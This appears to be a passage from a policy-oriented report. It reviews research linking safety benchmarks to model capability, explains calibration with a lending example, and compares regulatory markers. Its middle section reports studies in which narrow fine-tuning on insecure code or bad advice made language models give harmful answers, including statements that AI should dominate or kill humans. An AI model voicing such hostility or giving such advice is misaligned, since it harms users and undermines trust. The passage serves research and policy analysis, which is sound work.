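Ren and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They wanted to discourage "safetywashing", in which developers present a more capable model as a safer one. They collected the results of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means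 that more capable models tend to score as less safe. They repeated the analysis with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models for which they had compute estimates.

| Area and what the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Ethics: recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
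| Ethics: not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias: avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Truthfulness: avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight: questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Robustness: deliberately difficult language questions (ANLI) | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Robustness: resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31.4% | −15.2% |
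| Weapons: lacking knowledge useful for biological attacks | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Size therefore affects different problems differently, even within one area of research. More capable models did better on the difficult language questions but not on prompts written to defeat their safety training. They were also more likely to flatter users and to have dangerous knowledge, which fits Hendrycks and colleagues' concern about cases where capability reduces safety.

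The direction can also change over time. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned language models that produced more misconceptions as they grew. By 2024, more capable chat models avoided misconceptions better on TruthfulQA.

The high correlation for alignment is based on MT-Bench, which measures people's preferences between answers. MT-Bench does not test whether a model has acquired a goal of its own, so the correlation cannot show that larger models are safer in that respect.

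Calibration is the one result that carries over directly to a model like the lender's. Ren and colleagues compared two measures across language models. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probabilities and what happened, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error, which looks only at whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, had a correlation of 20.1%. The reason is that

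$$\text{Brier score} = \text{squared calibration error} + \text{refinement}$$

where refinement is lower when a model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

Suppose 12% of the lender's applicants default. A model that predicts a 12% chance of default for everyone has no calibration error, and its refinement term is $0.12\times0.88$, or about 0.106. Another model correctly predicts 4% for half the applicants and 20% for the other half. It has no calibration error either, but its refinement term is $(0.04\times0.96+0.20\times0.80)/2$, or about 0.099. Its Brier score is better only because it separates lower-risk applicants from higher-risk ones. A bigger model could improve the lender's Brier score by separating applicants better, even as its probabilities became less well calibrated.

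The study leaves out anomaly detection, transparency and planted backdoors, which lacked well-established benchmarks, so it covers little about monitoring except calibration. The smallest chat model had about half a billion parameters, so most of the correlations are among general-purpose models.

### Misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning the language model GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some that said AI should dominate or kill humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The term refers to harmful behaviour outside the subject of the model's new training. If a model trained to give bad medical advice became hostile to humans, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, would count the hostility as emergent misalignment but not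 the bad medical advice.

Later studies disagree about whether size matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only two of the open models became consistently more misaligned in both runs, which used different random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. They also cite 2025 work by Dickson and colleagues on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models in that work tended to be less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant.

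Smaller models can still react strongly to other data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Training on the career advice also affected its answers about its worldview and everyday relationships.

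The mix of training data also seems to matter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary conversation. Only one showed a significant effect, at 18%. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data. When they trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, the effect was close to zero, so the harmful answers caused it, not the prompts. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in different ways, which makes any single correlation with size harder to interpret.

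Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers train and test. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

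The change to the model can also be very small. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 work by Turner and colleagues, among others, in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter changes a table of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, training sets only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

A regulator who counted only parameters or training compute would miss the 7-billion-parameter model. But the evidence does not apply to the lender's formula, because the formula only estimates default. Training it on false records would make those estimates wrong without causing bad behavior on other subjects.

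### What each marker would miss

The health-cost algorithm, the Dutch risk model and the lender's formula all affected, or could affect, people's access to something they needed. The table compares how well different markers would identify such cases.

| Marker | What it is useful for | Harms of simple models that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters or training compute | Finding models likely to have new abilities | Nearly all of them, including wrongful loan refusals |
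| Capability level | Choosing safeguards against severe misuse or loss of control | Harms that need no dangerous ability, such as ranking patients by cost |
| Generality | Finding models whose uses and abilities nobody can list | Every harm from a model with one task |
| Autonomy | Finding systems that act without a person's approval | Bad scores that a person then acts on |
| Intended use | Finding decisions that affect people's health, rights or money | Harms in uses that the law does not list |
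| Developer's revenue | Sparing small firms expensive duties | Wrongful refusals by a small lender |

Autonomy can be a useful marker even for a formula that only outputs a number. If the lender's software turns people down automatically, the whole system acts without approval, however simple its model. But officials in the Dutch benefits case reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, so a rule covering only fully automatic decisions might not have applied.

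Intended use is the best criterion for simple models because it is tied to the decision that can hurt someone. It would apply equally to the lender's formula, a random forest that replaced it and a language model that assessed loan applications. It works less well for a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it.
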